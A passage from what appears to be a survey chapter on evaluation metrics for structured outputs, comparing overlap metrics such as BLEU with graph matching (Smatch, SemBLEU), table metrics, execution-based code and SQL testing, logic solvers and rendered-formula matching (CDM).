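Moryossef and colleagues compared the symbol distance metric with BLEU, chrF and CLIPScore. CLIPScore was designed for image captions. It uses a model called CLIP to turn an image or a caption into a vector, then measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For SignWriting, the toolkit draws the output and the reference as pictures and compares them. This avoids the problems of coordinates and listing order, since the pictures contain neither.

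Two SignBank tests evaluated all four metrics. The first scored random pairs from 1,000 signs. Most of these pairs are unrelated, so a good metric should give them low scores. The second searched the whole collection for the nearest neighbours of "Hello", in three written forms.

| Metric | Scores of random pairs | Neighbours of "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Close to zero | Often misses the closest signs |
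| chrF | Spread more widely | Slightly worse than BLEU |
| CLIPScore | Bunched around a high value | Often fails to separate signs with small but important differences |
| Symbol distance | Mostly low, with a tail of higher scores | Consistently finds signs that look and mean more nearly the same |

CLIPScore fails because SignWriting looks nothing like CLIP's training images. CLIP treats every sign as a few black marks on a white background, so it gives them all similar scores.

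Passing the random-pair test is weak evidence that a metric works, because a metric that gave 0 to every pair of different signs would pass perfectly. BLEU comes close to doing that. Shterionov also points out that nobody had measured how similar the sampled signs were, so there is no way to tell which low scores were correct.

The neighbour search is closer to what a user needs, but it covers three forms of a single sign, and the researchers judged the results by eye. Shterionov's objection that they never defined closeness matters most here. If closeness means similar symbols in similar places, the symbol distance metric is almost certain to score best, because that is what it computes. If closeness means similar meaning, someone has to say which signs mean the same, and the metric does not relate symbols to meaning. Shterionov therefore rejects the claim that it captures differences critical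 to meaning, and asks for the missing formulas.

Moryossef and colleagues acknowledge that the metric still needs a quantitative comparison with human judgements. *SignWriting Similarity*, a description card for the metric, repeats this caveat but adds that a score above 0.8 is typically considered very good for a single sign. Little evidence supports that threshold until someone compares the scores with readers' ratings, and a different γ would change it.

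The toolkit now includes another version, Similarity v2, which Moryossef and colleagues describe in the documentation as an "improved, name-aware symbol distance". This suggests that it also uses the symbols' names, but the overview doesn't explain how. They reran the neighbour search with BLEU, chrF and both versions of Similarity, but dropped CLIPScore because processing 230,000 pictures for each query takes too long. They warn that every metric makes errors in this search, including Similarity v2.

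### Graphs of meaning

The distance between two symbols does not depend on how the metric pairs the others, so the Hungarian algorithm can find the best pairing quickly. *SignWriting Similarity* notes that this independence may also make the metric miss larger patterns in complex signs. In a graph, the links between parts carry much of the meaning, so a metric has to compare them too.

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. The nodes stand for events and things, and labelled links record who does what to whom. Cai and Knight (2013) introduced Smatch, the metric researchers still use most to score parsers, the programs that produce these graphs from sentences.

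Smatch breaks each graph into triples, which are three-part statements. Cai and Knight compare the graph for "the boy wants to go" with the graph for "the boy wants the football". The labels `want-01` and `go-01` are numbered verb senses, ARG0 is the one who wants or goes, and ARG1 is what he wants. Each graph names its nodes with arbitrary letters, so Smatch must first match the letters in one graph to those in the other.

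| Reference: "the boy wants to go" | Output: "the boy wants the football" | Match |
|---|---|---|
| a is `want-01` | x is `want-01` | Yes |
| b is `boy` | y is `boy` | Yes |
| c is `go-01` | z is `football` | No |
| ARG0 of a is b | ARG0 of x is y | Yes |
| ARG1 of a is c | ARG1 of x is z | Yes |
| ARG0 of c is b | – | No |

Four triples match, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.73. There are six ways to pair the letters, and the other five give F1 scores of 0.36 or less. Smatch is the highest F1 over all one-to-one pairings. The order in which a parser lists the triples doesn't affect the score.

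Finding that pairing is much harder than matching symbols in a sign, because a link matches only if both of its ends do, so the best match for one node depends on the matches chosen for its neighbours. Two graphs with ten nodes each have 3,628,800 possible pairings, and Cai and Knight proved that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is always exact and always fast. Their program instead starts from some pairing, repeatedly makes the single change that gains the most triples, and stops when no change helps. A single random start found the best score only 66.5 per cent of the time. Starting from nodes with the same concept, and repeating the search from four random starts, found it every time in their test.

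#### SemBLEU

Song and Gildea (2019), in *SemBleu*, objected to these search errors and to Smatch's generosity. Smatch gives 25 to the graphs for "The girl asked the boy to leave" and "The woman made two pies", because both have an ARG0 link and an ARG1 link. SemBLEU avoids the pairing of nodes by replacing the letters with the concepts themselves and counting n-grams along the links. The graph for "the boy wants to go" has seven:

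| Length | N-grams |
|---|---|
| 1 | `want-01`; `boy`; `go-01` |
| 2 | `want-01` ARG0 `boy`; `want-01` ARG1 `go-01`; `go-01` ARG0 `boy` |
| 3 | `want-01` ARG1 `go-01` ARG0 `boy` |

SemBLEU otherwise follows BLEU, with n-grams up to length 3 and a brevity penalty that counts nodes and links. If a parser writes `girl` for `boy` and gets everything else right, Smatch matches five of six triples and gives 83.3. SemBLEU misses one unigram, two bigrams and the only trigram, so its precisions are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is zero without smoothing and 48.1 with the smoothing that Song and Gildea use.

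SemBLEU took half a second to score 1,368 pairs of graphs, while Smatch took almost two minutes. Song and Gildea also asked three annotators to choose the better of two parser outputs in 200 comparisons. SemBLEU agreed with the majority in 81.5 per cent of them and Smatch in 76.5 per cent. The difference is ten comparisons, which could be chance, and the annotators agreed unanimously on only 142 of the 200.

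#### Testing the metrics against principles

*AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles* (Opitz, Parcalabescu and Frank, 2020) sets out the properties a metric for meaning graphs should have and checks both metrics against them.

| Principle | Smatch | SemBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Scores run from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Equivalent graphs, and only those, get full marks | Yes | No |
| Swapping output and reference leaves the score unchanged | Yes, apart from small search errors | No |
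| Every run gives the same score | Yes, apart from small search errors | Yes |
| No part of the graph has unintended extra weight | Yes | No |
| The score rises with the share of matching triples | Yes | No |
| Similar concepts earn partial credit | No | No |

SemBLEU can give a perfect score to two graphs with different meanings because it discards the variables that identify each node. For example, a graph in which a man sees himself in another man has the same concepts and n-grams as one in which he sees that other man instead, so SemBLEU scores them as a perfect match.

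SemBLEU also depends on the order of comparison. Opitz and colleagues found that swapping the two graphs changed the score in 88.8 per cent of pairs, and by 3.2 points on average over all pairs. One pair scored 42.2 in one order and 80.3 in the other. BLEU is also asymmetric, but on translated sentences the average change was only 0.2 points, so applying the formula to graphs instead of sentences made the asymmetry about sixteen times larger.

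SemBLEU gives some nodes unintended weight because they appear in more n-grams than others. In a tree where every branching node has three children, one wrong branching node can make 18 n-grams wrong, while three wrong leaves together make nine wrong. In Smatch, the same errors make four and three triples wrong, respectively. Negation in AMR is always a leaf, so SemBLEU penalizes a parser only lightly for dropping the "not" from a sentence. The same edge effect occurs when BLEU scores short strings, except that there the weight depends on position in the list rather than in the graph.

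These differences affect which parser ranks higher. On a standard test set, the parser GPLA scored above another called Top-Down on Smatch (74.5 to 73.2) but below it on SemBLEU (54.2 to 54.5). On individual sentences, the two metrics gave the higher score to different parses in 18 to 20 per cent of cases.

Opitz and colleagues also proposed S²match, which is meant to satisfy the principle that both metrics fail. It gives partial credit to concepts with similar word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words occur. Smatch gives "The cat sprints" a score of 0.25 against both "The kitten runs" and "The giraffe sleeps". S²match raises the first score to 0.39 and leaves the second at 0.25. When two annotators checked 100 graphs whose scores S²match had raised, both called the newly matched concepts similar or extremely similar in 68 per cent of cases and dissimilar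 in 25 per cent.

Partial credit is hard to judge in one of those cases. The reference for "The unusual development" had `usual` with a negation mark, and the parser wrote `unusual` without one. S²match paired the two words and added 14 points. The annotators marked the words as dissimilar because they are opposites, but with the negation the two graphs mean nearly the same thing.

The three metrics had similar correlations with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. The correlations were 0.52 for SemBLEU and 0.55 for the other two on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.64 on another. All of these fall in Reiter's Low band.

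#### Later work on the same question

In *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO*, Opitz, Daza and Frank (2021) built a larger benchmark from three sets of rated sentence pairs. They added versions of the graphs rewritten with the same meaning, and versions with roles swapped, so that "The tiger bites the snake" becomes "The snake bites the tiger". The table gives correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, for one of the three sets, and the average over all twelve tests.

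| Metric | Sentence similarity | After adding swapped roles | Average of twelve tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemBLEU, single nodes only | 66.0 | 2.0 | 41.1 |
| SemBLEU, up to 2 nodes | 60.6 | 44.5 | 48.9 |
| SemBLEU, up to 3 nodes | 56.5 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Smatch | 58.5 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| S²match | 58.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Learned graph matching | 66.9 | 55.0 | 54.9 |

The top row shows the risk of validating a metric only on ordinary data. On such data, a metric that counts shared concepts and ignores every link agrees with people better than Smatch does, but that agreement disappears when the test includes two sentences with the same words in opposite roles.

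The learned metric in the last row first describes each node's surroundings by mixing in its neighbours' word vectors. It then finds the way to turn one graph's nodes into the other's with the least total change, and one node may correspond to several. Training on human ratings sets the weight of each kind of link, so a link that marks negation can count for more than one that marks a minor detail. Without this training, the same method scored only 14.0 on the swapped roles. The benchmark gives the learned metric an advantage, since its training and test pairs come from the same datasets. A parser produced the graphs, and an annotator who checked 300 of them found critical errors in 9 per cent.

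Smatch also fails the principle that equivalent graphs get full marks. AMR's guidelines let annotators write some relations, such as location, either as a link or as a separate node. In *SMATCH++*, Opitz (2023) rewrote the references of a standard test set in the second style and scored them against the originals. The Smatch score was 73.9, although the meaning was identical. One parser's score fell from 81.4 to 60.9 when only the references changed style. After Opitz converted both sides to one style, the references scored 100 against each other and the parser scored 82.8. Smatch's matching handles differences in triple order and node names, but other equivalent notations still need to be converted to a canonical form.

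Search turned out to be a smaller problem. Opitz scored 1,371 pairs of graphs with an exact method in 98 seconds, compared with 50 for the hill-climbing program, and the parsers' scores rose by at most 0.3 points. On the larger graphs of the second style, the hill-climbing program's scores were about a point too low, and the exact method reached its 240-second time limit on two graphs. A compression step cut the exact method's time to 11.7 seconds without changing the parsers' ranking, but it lowered their scores by 8 to 11 points, so scores with and without compression are not comparable.

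A single score also gives little information about what went wrong, as *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) points out. The six parsers Opitz evaluated scored between 73.3 and 81.5 overall, but between 31.2 and 47.8 on the parts of the graphs that express causes.

Smatch's pairing of nodes can mislead anyone who uses it to find errors. In *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*, Zeman and Gamba (2026) object that Smatch pairs as many nodes as it can, related or not. In two hypothetical annotations of "You are the manager of the business", it pairs the person addressed in one with the speaker in the other, because both are labelled `person`. Uniform Meaning Representation extends AMR to many languages, and most of its nodes record the words they come from. Zeman and Gamba's program pairs nodes that come from the same words. It pairs nodes without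 word links only if they have the same concept, and leaves the rest unpaired.

On 209 English sentences, Smatch scored a set of automatically converted graphs at 32.4, and Zeman and Gamba's program scored them at 25.1. One of the two researchers checked 203 nodes that the program had left unpaired and agreed with 82 per cent of those decisions. However, the method depends on links between nodes and words, and 53 per cent of nodes in the Sanapaná data have none, partly because speakers often leave out the subject.

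Parser researchers have responded by using several metrics. *SETUP* (2025) reports three metrics for one parser, and *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) compares candidate graphs using five, including Smatch, Smatch++ and S²match.

### Tables

A table also has structure that a string hides, since two cells in the same column may be far apart in the text. *Image-based table recognition* (2019) introduced TEDS, tree-edit-distance-based similarity, for programs that read tables from pictures. In HTML, the code of web pages, a table is a tree. The root contains a header part and a body part, these contain rows, and the rows contain cells. The tree edit distance d is the lowest total cost of inserting, deleting and replacing nodes to turn one tree into the other, and

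TEDS = 1 − d / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

where |T₁| and |T₂| are the numbers of nodes. Replacing one cell's text with another's costs between 0 and 1, depending on how many characters differ. This gives partial credit for small reading errors. When the researchers corrupted the text of cells in a set of real tables, TEDS fell steadily from 90 to 40 per cent as the corruption rose from 10 to 90 per cent.

A known weakness of TEDS is that its tree has a node for each row but none for each column. A table with four rows and four columns has 23 nodes: the root, the head and body, four rows and 16 cells. A model that misses the last row loses five nodes and scores 78.3, while one that misses the last column loses four and scores 82.6, even though the two errors are equally bad for a reader.

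GriTS, another table metric, treats the table as a grid and aligns it along rows and columns (*ConRTF*, 2026). Unlike TEDS, it ignores which cells are headers, according to *PubTables-v2* (2025). If a model puts the header row of the same table into the body and leaves out the header part, TEDS is 87.0 because the tree needs three edits, even though every cell is in the right place. Whether that penalty is fair depends on how the user will use the headers. *ConRTF* reports both metrics.

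Papers define TEDS differently. *LIFT* (2026) divides the distance by the sum of the two trees' sizes instead of the larger size, and counts any text change as one edit. The missing row in the tree above then scores 87.8 instead of 78.3. *MORE* (2026), a multilingual document-reading benchmark, divides by the larger size when scoring tables. It scores formulas with a different metric, which matches characters in rendered images.

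### Where partial credit fits

Matching works well when the parts are easy to identify and a nearly correct part is almost as useful as a correct one. A hand one unit out of place meets both conditions, and so does a table cell with a misspelt name. A cell that reads 1,250 instead of 7,250 does not, because someone who needs the figure would rather have an empty cell than a wrong number. Since one character in five is wrong, the error adds only 0.2 to the edit distance, and the table of 23 nodes still scores 99.1.

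Meaning graphs have the same problem with negation. The graph for "the boy does not want to go" has the six triples from before and a seventh that marks the negation. A parser that misses the seventh gets a Smatch score of 92.3, though its graph means the opposite, while one that writes `girl` for `boy` gets 85.7. Such cases are common in program code, where `<` and `<=` look alike but can give different results. For outputs like these, a separate check on the critical parts is more useful than a finer-grained similarity score.

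Weights can express which parts are critical, but they have to be learned or set by hand. Opitz, Daza and Frank learned their weights from training sets with 13,825 rated sentence pairs in total. Moryossef and colleagues had no ratings of signs and set their weights by hand, though they suggest machine learning as a next step.

The work also doesn't carry over between formats. A distance between handshapes can't compare table cells, and the Hungarian algorithm can't replace Smatch's search because it ignores links between parts. Developers of a new format have to decide what its parts are, define a distance between them and choose a penalty for missing ones. Until they have human ratings, the best way to check those choices is to score small edits whose effect they already know.

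## Running or rendering the output

Researchers can run or render some structured outputs and compare the results instead of the text. A program computes a result, a database query returns rows, and a LaTeX formula renders as an image. For programs and queries, this is called execution-based evaluation. A correct program gets full marks even if its text looks nothing like the reference.

### Programs

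*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on its early code-writing model Codex, set out a method that many later benchmarks follow. Its test set, HumanEval, contains 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and comes with 7.7 unit tests on average. A unit test calls the function with a chosen input and compares the result with the correct answer. A program counts as correct only if it passes all its tests.

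Researchers usually report the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If one of four programs passes, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8 per cent on HumanEval and a pass@100 of 72.3 per cent, so a pass rate means little without its k.

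Chen and colleagues also computed BLEU for all this model's programs against the reference solutions. For each problem, they compared the scores of passing and failing programs. The distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. The paper plots only four randomly chosen problems, but each plot covers a single problem, so differences in length or difficulty between problems can't explain the overlap. *VerilogEval* (2023) shows the same pattern for two tasks in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

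Unit tests also pass some incorrect programs, because they cover only some inputs. *EvalPlus Poster* gives an example from HumanEval, a task to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. Python lists a set of very small numbers in ascending order, so the function returned the correct `[2, 3]` for `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`, and it passed HumanEval's tests. When both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`, it returned `[8, 1, 6]`. The paper behind the poster, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), uses automated testing to strengthen such benchmarks.

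#### Concurrent programs

Unit tests are weaker still for concurrent programs, which run several threads of work at once. The result can depend on which thread goes first, so a faulty program may pass a test many times before it fails. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tests with a model checker, Java Pathfinder, which works through the possible orders in which the threads can take their steps. It looks for errors such as deadlocks, where threads wait for each other forever, and race conditions, where threads use the same variable without coordinating.

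The benchmark has 115 Java problems. Forty-three come from a standard textbook, and the other 72 are variants that a language model wrote and the researchers checked. Each problem limits the threads and repetitions because the number of possible execution orders grows very quickly as threads are added. The checker also stops at a time limit, or at ten times the depth it needed for the reference program. A program passes if it compiles, starts more than one thread and triggers no error.

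Huang and colleagues tested 23 models and compared their pass rates with their CodeBLEU scores. They used only CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow parts, which should reflect a program's logic better than token overlap does. The table shows six of the models, with one program per problem and CodeBLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Programs that passed | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 of 115 (77.4%) | 57.6 |
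| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 of 115 (49.6%) | 51.4 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 48 of 115 (41.7%) | 45.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33 of 115 (28.7%) | 47.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 4 of 115 (3.5%) | 53.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 of 115 (2.6%) | 50.3 |

Zephyr 7B scores higher than Llama 3.3 70B, although Llama solved 14 times as many problems. Compilation failures explain much of this mismatch. By the paper's count, 103 of Mistral 7B's 115 programs did not compile. In a sample of 125 compilation failures across the models, 71 per cent were syntax errors and 26 per cent were missing import lines. Either error makes a program useless but changes little of its syntax tree.

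CodeBLEU does less badly over all 23 models, where its published averages have a correlation of 0.72 with the published pass rates, in Reiter's Medium band. The metric can roughly separate strong models from weak ones, but it fails badly for some models and can't be trusted for close comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 has the highest CodeBLEU, 57.9, though GPT-5 solved 11 more problems.

CodeBLEU does worse on individual programs. Correct programs had a higher median score (53.6) than incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. Huang and colleagues also found that the average score for passing programs barely differed from the average for all programs.

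The model checker can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed and found nine wrong. In one of them, every thread created its own copy of an object that the threads were supposed to share. The threads never interacted, so there was no race condition or deadlock to find. The benchmark may also fail correct programs, because it counts a program as wrong if the checker crashes or runs out of resources. Such cases made up 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures. If all 15 programs were correct, its pass rate would be 80.9 per cent instead of 67.8.

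The number of attempts also affects which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.1 beats GPT-4o by 67.8 per cent to 60.0 with one program per problem, but GPT-4o leads by 82.6 per cent to 79.1 with three.

### Database queries

SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a database. Execution accuracy is the share of a model's queries that return the same result as the reference query when both run on a test database. Suppose the question is which nurses are over 30, and the reference query is:

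`SELECT name FROM staff WHERE job = 'nurse' AND age > 30`

The test database lists three people: Ana, a nurse aged 45; Ben, a nurse aged 28; and Carla, a doctor aged 50. The table shows three queries a model might write, all of which begin like the reference. BLEU treats each word, symbol and quoted value as a token.

| End of the model's query | BLEU | Result | Result after adding Dee, a nurse aged 30 |
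|---|---|---|---|
| `WHERE age > 30 AND job = 'nurse'` | 53.3 | Ana | Ana |
| `WHERE job = 'nurse' AND age >= 30` | 82.7 | Ana | Ana, Dee |
| `WHERE name = 'Ana'` | 32.8 | Ana | Ana |

Only the first query is correct, and BLEU scores it far below the second. Execution accuracy on the original database gives all three full marks, because the wrong queries happen to return the right row. Once Dee is added, the second query fails. The third still passes until the database contains another nurse over 30.

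Small databases make it likely that a wrong query will return the same result as the reference query by chance, and the risk is especially high when that result is empty. If the reference query looked for nurses over 30 and the database had none, it would return nothing, and so would any query for a job or an age that nobody has.

Researchers can reduce the problem by running both queries on several databases and requiring the same result on each. To build these databases, they can change one detail of the reference query, such as replacing `>` with `>=` or dropping a condition, and add rows until the changed query returns a different result. Repeating this for every detail produces a set of databases that catches the most likely mistakes. A wrong query can still pass, but only if its mistake is one the researchers did not anticipate.

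This approach is called test-suite evaluation. Zhong and colleagues proposed it for SQL in 2020, and Suo and Emami (2026) adapted it to logical formulas in *Quizzing the Translation*.

### Logic and formal mathematics

First-order logic expresses sentences with symbols such as ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") and predicates such as Nurse(x). A program called a solver can compare two formulas without sample data by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If it proves that no such situation exists, the formulas are logically equivalent.

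The solver needs both formulas to use the same predicate names. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, discuss the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference has separate predicates for being a country and being in the EU. A model might combine them:

- Reference: ∀x (Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))
- Output: ∀y (CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

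Brunello and colleagues regard the output as a correct translation, but its BLEU score is 18 if every symbol is a token. It scores 87.5 on logical equivalence (LE), which pairs up the predicates and compares the two formulas' truth tables. Despite its name, LE does not test logical equivalence, because it ignores the quantifiers ∀ ("every") and ∃ ("some"). It would give a perfect score to a formula that has ∃ where the reference has ∀ but is otherwise identical.

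Papers still report both LE and BLEU. *A First-Order Logic-Based Alternative to Reward Models in RLHF* (2025) gives GPT-3.5 an LE of 80.2 and a BLEU of 37.0 on FOLIO, a dataset of sentences paired with expert-written formulas. Neither score is the percentage of translations that are correct.

#### BLEU against a solver

Brunello and colleagues gave models the list of predicates to use and checked with the solver Z3 whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. They used 159 logic exercises and 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. The table shows the percentage of equivalent formulas, the average BLEU score, and the correlation between each formula's BLEU score and Z3's result.

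| Model | Exercises: equivalent | BLEU | Correlation | FOLIO: equivalent | BLEU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84 | 86 | 0.56 | 73 | 85 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 87 | 0.49 | 80 | 88 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 84 | 0.60 | 72 | 84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 | 83 | 0.66 | 74 | 84 | 0.83 |

BLEU does well on FOLIO, where every correlation is at least 0.80. The given predicates probably help, because a model that uses them doesn't lose matches by choosing different names. BLEU on FOLIO was between 84 and 88 in this study, compared with 37 in the paper that reported LE, though the models and scoring programs also differ. On the exercises, all four correlations are in Reiter's Low band. GPT-4o mini and o3-mini differ by ten points in correct formulas but by only one point in BLEU.

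A solver's verdict is reliable only if the reference is correct. Brunello and colleagues examined 302 FOLIO sentences that GPT-4o mini and o3-mini got wrong on every attempt, and found that the reference was wrong in 93 of them. One reference for "Some musicians love music" was ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if even one person is not a musician. The solver marked o3-mini wrong for correctly using ∧ ("and") in place of the arrow. BLEU, with every symbol as a token, would give o3-mini's formula 80.0. A faulty reference can therefore make a correct answer fail a strict check completely, while only lowering its overlap score.

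#### Degrees of error

An equivalence check gives only a yes or a no. To measure how wrong a formula is, Suo and Emami derived a set of probes from each reference and used a theorem prover to check which ones the formula implies. Take the sentence "Every car has a black, round wheel". A correct formula must imply that every car has a wheel, that every car has a black wheel, and so on. These are the positive probes, and there are five of them, including the full reference. The formula must not imply the contrastive probes, which are stronger statements, such as that everything has a black, round wheel, whether it is a car or not. The score, called SIV, is an F1 over both kinds of probe. A translation that leaves out "black" implies three of the five positive probes and none of the contrastive ones, so it scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 5) = 0.75.

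The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for SIV and older metrics on 372 formulas made from 128 FOLIO sentences. A prover confirmed how each formula related to its reference.

| Formula compared with the reference | Number | BLEU | SIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, but written in another notation | 105 | 48.5 | 100 |
| Too strong, such as an added condition | 58 | 39.6 | 92.9 |
| Too weak, such as a missing detail | 25 | 31.5 | 44.2 |
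| Too weak, with the main structure broken, such as "some" for "every" | 184 | 39.7 | 5.2 |

BLEU scores formulas with a broken structure higher than those that only lack a detail, because changing a quantifier replaces one symbol while leaving out a detail removes several. Equivalent formulas lose half of BLEU's scale because their notation differs. When Suo and Emami printed the outputs and references with the same program, BLEU rose to 100 for all 105 equivalent formulas. A canonical form therefore removes the loss from notation, but BLEU still ranks a broken structure above a missing detail.

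The comparison favours SIV in some ways. Suo and Emami decided which errors count as more severe, and some of their edits for making wrong formulas resemble those they used to build the probes. SIV kept most of its advantage when they removed the shared edits. There is less evidence from real translations, because experts found only ten errors among the 185 outputs whose vocabulary could be matched to the reference. The probability that a metric scored a correct translation above a wrong one was 0.84 for SIV and 0.71 for BLEU, but with so few errors the confidence intervals overlap widely. Suo and Emami also found that when models could choose their own predicates, 71 to 78 per cent of translations used different ones from the reference. Their program can match some of these automatically and flags the scores of the rest as unreliable.

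#### Lean statements

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. If a model translates a theorem from English into Lean, the proof checker can confirm that the statement is well formed, but not that it means the same thing as the English.

*Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) compares automatic metrics with the verdicts of four Lean experts on statements from the miniF2F and ProofNet collections. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. BLEU reached 0.368 on miniF2F and 0.398 on ProofNet. Definitional equality, which accepts a statement only if Lean can reduce it and the reference to the same expression, did worse, at 0.314 and 0.015. On ProofNet it accepted only 6 per cent of the statements that the experts considered correct. So a formal check that is too strict can be less useful than BLEU.

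*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes a looser check, in which Lean tries to prove each statement from the other. The simplest version misses many equivalent pairs. An extended version, BEq+, finds more of them, and its results correlate strongly with human evaluation. A failed attempt does not show that two statements differ, since the proof may be too hard to find. The prover also has to be limited to short, simple steps. Any two true theorems imply each other, however unrelated, so if the prover could prove both from scratch, the check would count them as equivalent.

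### Rendered formulas

A LaTeX formula doesn't run, but it prints. TeXBLEU still compares the source code of two formulas, whereas character detection matching, or CDM, compares their printed images. It appeared in *Image Over Text* (2024), a paper about programs that read formulas from pictures, and works in four steps:

1. **Locate the characters.** The program splits both formulas into tokens and prints each token in its own colour. It can then find every character in the image by its colour and draw a box around it.
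2. **Pair the characters.** Optimal matching pairs the characters of the two images. The cost of a pair has three weighted parts: whether the characters are the same, how far apart their boxes are, and how far apart the tokens are in the source code. Identical characters cost 0 for the first part and different ones cost 1. Tokens that differ in the source but print alike, such as `(` and `\left(`, cost 0.05.
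3. **Discard bad pairs.** The program drops pairs of different characters. It then looks for one shift and change of size that carries the reference's characters onto the output's, and drops pairs that don't fit. This step is meant to catch cases such as 2³ and 3², which contain the same characters in different places. Several rounds allow for formulas that break across lines.
4. **Compute F1.** With TP surviving pairs, FP unmatched characters in the output and FN unmatched characters in the reference, CDM = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

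The polynomial `3x^{2}+5x^{3}+C` renders as nine characters. BLEU gave 27.6 to the same formula without braces and 80.0 to a version with 7 in place of 5. CDM gives the version without braces 100 because its image is identical to the original's. The version with the 7 has eight matched pairs and one unmatched character on each side, so it scores 16/18, or 88.9 out of 100. CDM ranks the two versions correctly, but it still gives the wrong formula a high score.

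*Image Over Text* gives the example of the equation (x+y)+z = x+(y+z). The reference has `\left(` and `\right)` for the brackets, and the model's output has plain ones. The two print the same, but the output's BLEU score was 44.9. A wrong output in the reference's style, with 2 printed in place of z, scored higher.

Style can also reverse a comparison between systems. On formulas from screenshots, the commercial program Mathpix beat the open model UniMERNet on BLEU, 81.8 to 61.6, but UniMERNet led on CDM, 94.6 to 92.4. The rankings differ because people made the references by correcting Mathpix's own output, so the references followed Mathpix's style. The BLEU scores already include a clean-up of braces and similar variations. CDM shares a code repository with UniMERNet, so the comparison doesn't come from a neutral party, but the origin of the references is still a good reason to distrust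 the BLEU ranking.

The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite 50 formulas in five ways each and checked that all 250 versions rendered the same as the originals. CDM gave every version a perfect score, while the BLEU scores were scattered.

#### Human comparisons

Annotators saw the printed reference and printed output for 1,008 outputs of one model, along with BLEU and CDM scores in random order. They preferred CDM's score in 64 per cent of cases and BLEU's in 3 per cent, found both good in 32 per cent, and found neither good in 1 per cent. *Image Over Text* adds the 64 and the 32 and reports 96 per cent consistency with human evaluation. The annotators found CDM's scores more believable than BLEU's, but they did not grade the formulas themselves, so the test does not measure how closely CDM follows people's judgments.

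CDM did much worse in a later study, *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (Horn and Keuper, 2025), in which 30 students rated 250 pairs of formulas from 0 to 10, with three ratings per pair. CDM's correlation with the average rating was 0.34, while BLEU and edit distance had no correlation with the ratings. Five language models, asked to grade the pairs for correctness, completeness and meaning, had correlations between 0.69 and 0.78.

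They found several causes for CDM's low figure. It sometimes gave perfect scores to formulas with misplaced superscripts or subscripts, so the third step doesn't catch all of these errors. It can't process Unicode symbols, which some programs output instead of LaTeX. It also counts every wrong character equally, although some errors matter far more than others. For example, an output with part of a large number wrong in a fraction got 92.9 from CDM but 3 out of 10 from the language model.

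Horn and Keuper left out every pair that both CDM and the language-model judge had scored as perfect, to concentrate on difficult cases, so CDM's correlation would probably be higher on an ordinary test set. The human ratings were also unstable. The three people who saw the misread fraction gave it 1, 3 and 9. Even so, the gap between 0.34 and 0.78 is large, and a researcher who cares about meaning should not rely on CDM alone. The language-model judges also sometimes gave less than full marks to formulas that print identically.

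Horn and Keuper also want `a/b` and `\frac{a}{b}` to count as equal. CDM can't do this, but counting them as different is better when evaluating a program that should reproduce a page exactly.

### Partial credit, hidden structure and missing references

Execution-based scoring usually gives 0 to a program that fails to run. CodeBLEU gave about 70 to a Java method with four mistakes, one of them a missing brace, whereas execution would give it the same score as an empty file. CDM also gives 0 to a formula that doesn't render. *Image Over Text* reports rendering and syntax errors in 13.8 per cent of the formulas from Pix2tex and 1.1 per cent of those from UniMERNet, so part of the gap between their CDM scores comes from formulas whose characters were never compared.

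One way to give partial credit is to report the share of tests a program passes. The APPS benchmark reported this along with the share of problems fully solved, but Chen and colleagues used only the share fully solved. Counting the tests passed can give credit to a useless program. One of the two tests shown on the EvalPlus poster compares a list with an empty one. The correct answer is an empty list, so a function that always returns an empty list passes.

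Rendering can hide differences in structure. The formulas `x^{23}` and `x^2{}^3` print almost identically, but the first has the single exponent 23 and the second has two separate exponents, 2 and 3. Software that computes with the formulas or reads them aloud to a blind user would treat them differently. Comparing images won't detect the difference, so these uses still need a source check.

Some outputs have no executable reference. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to describe code in English, they found no automatic way to check the descriptions, so they graded 1,640 by hand. Huang and colleagues left out problems that needed a database or a user interface. For the others, the textbook printed only fragments of code, so they had to write complete programs before they could evaluate anything.

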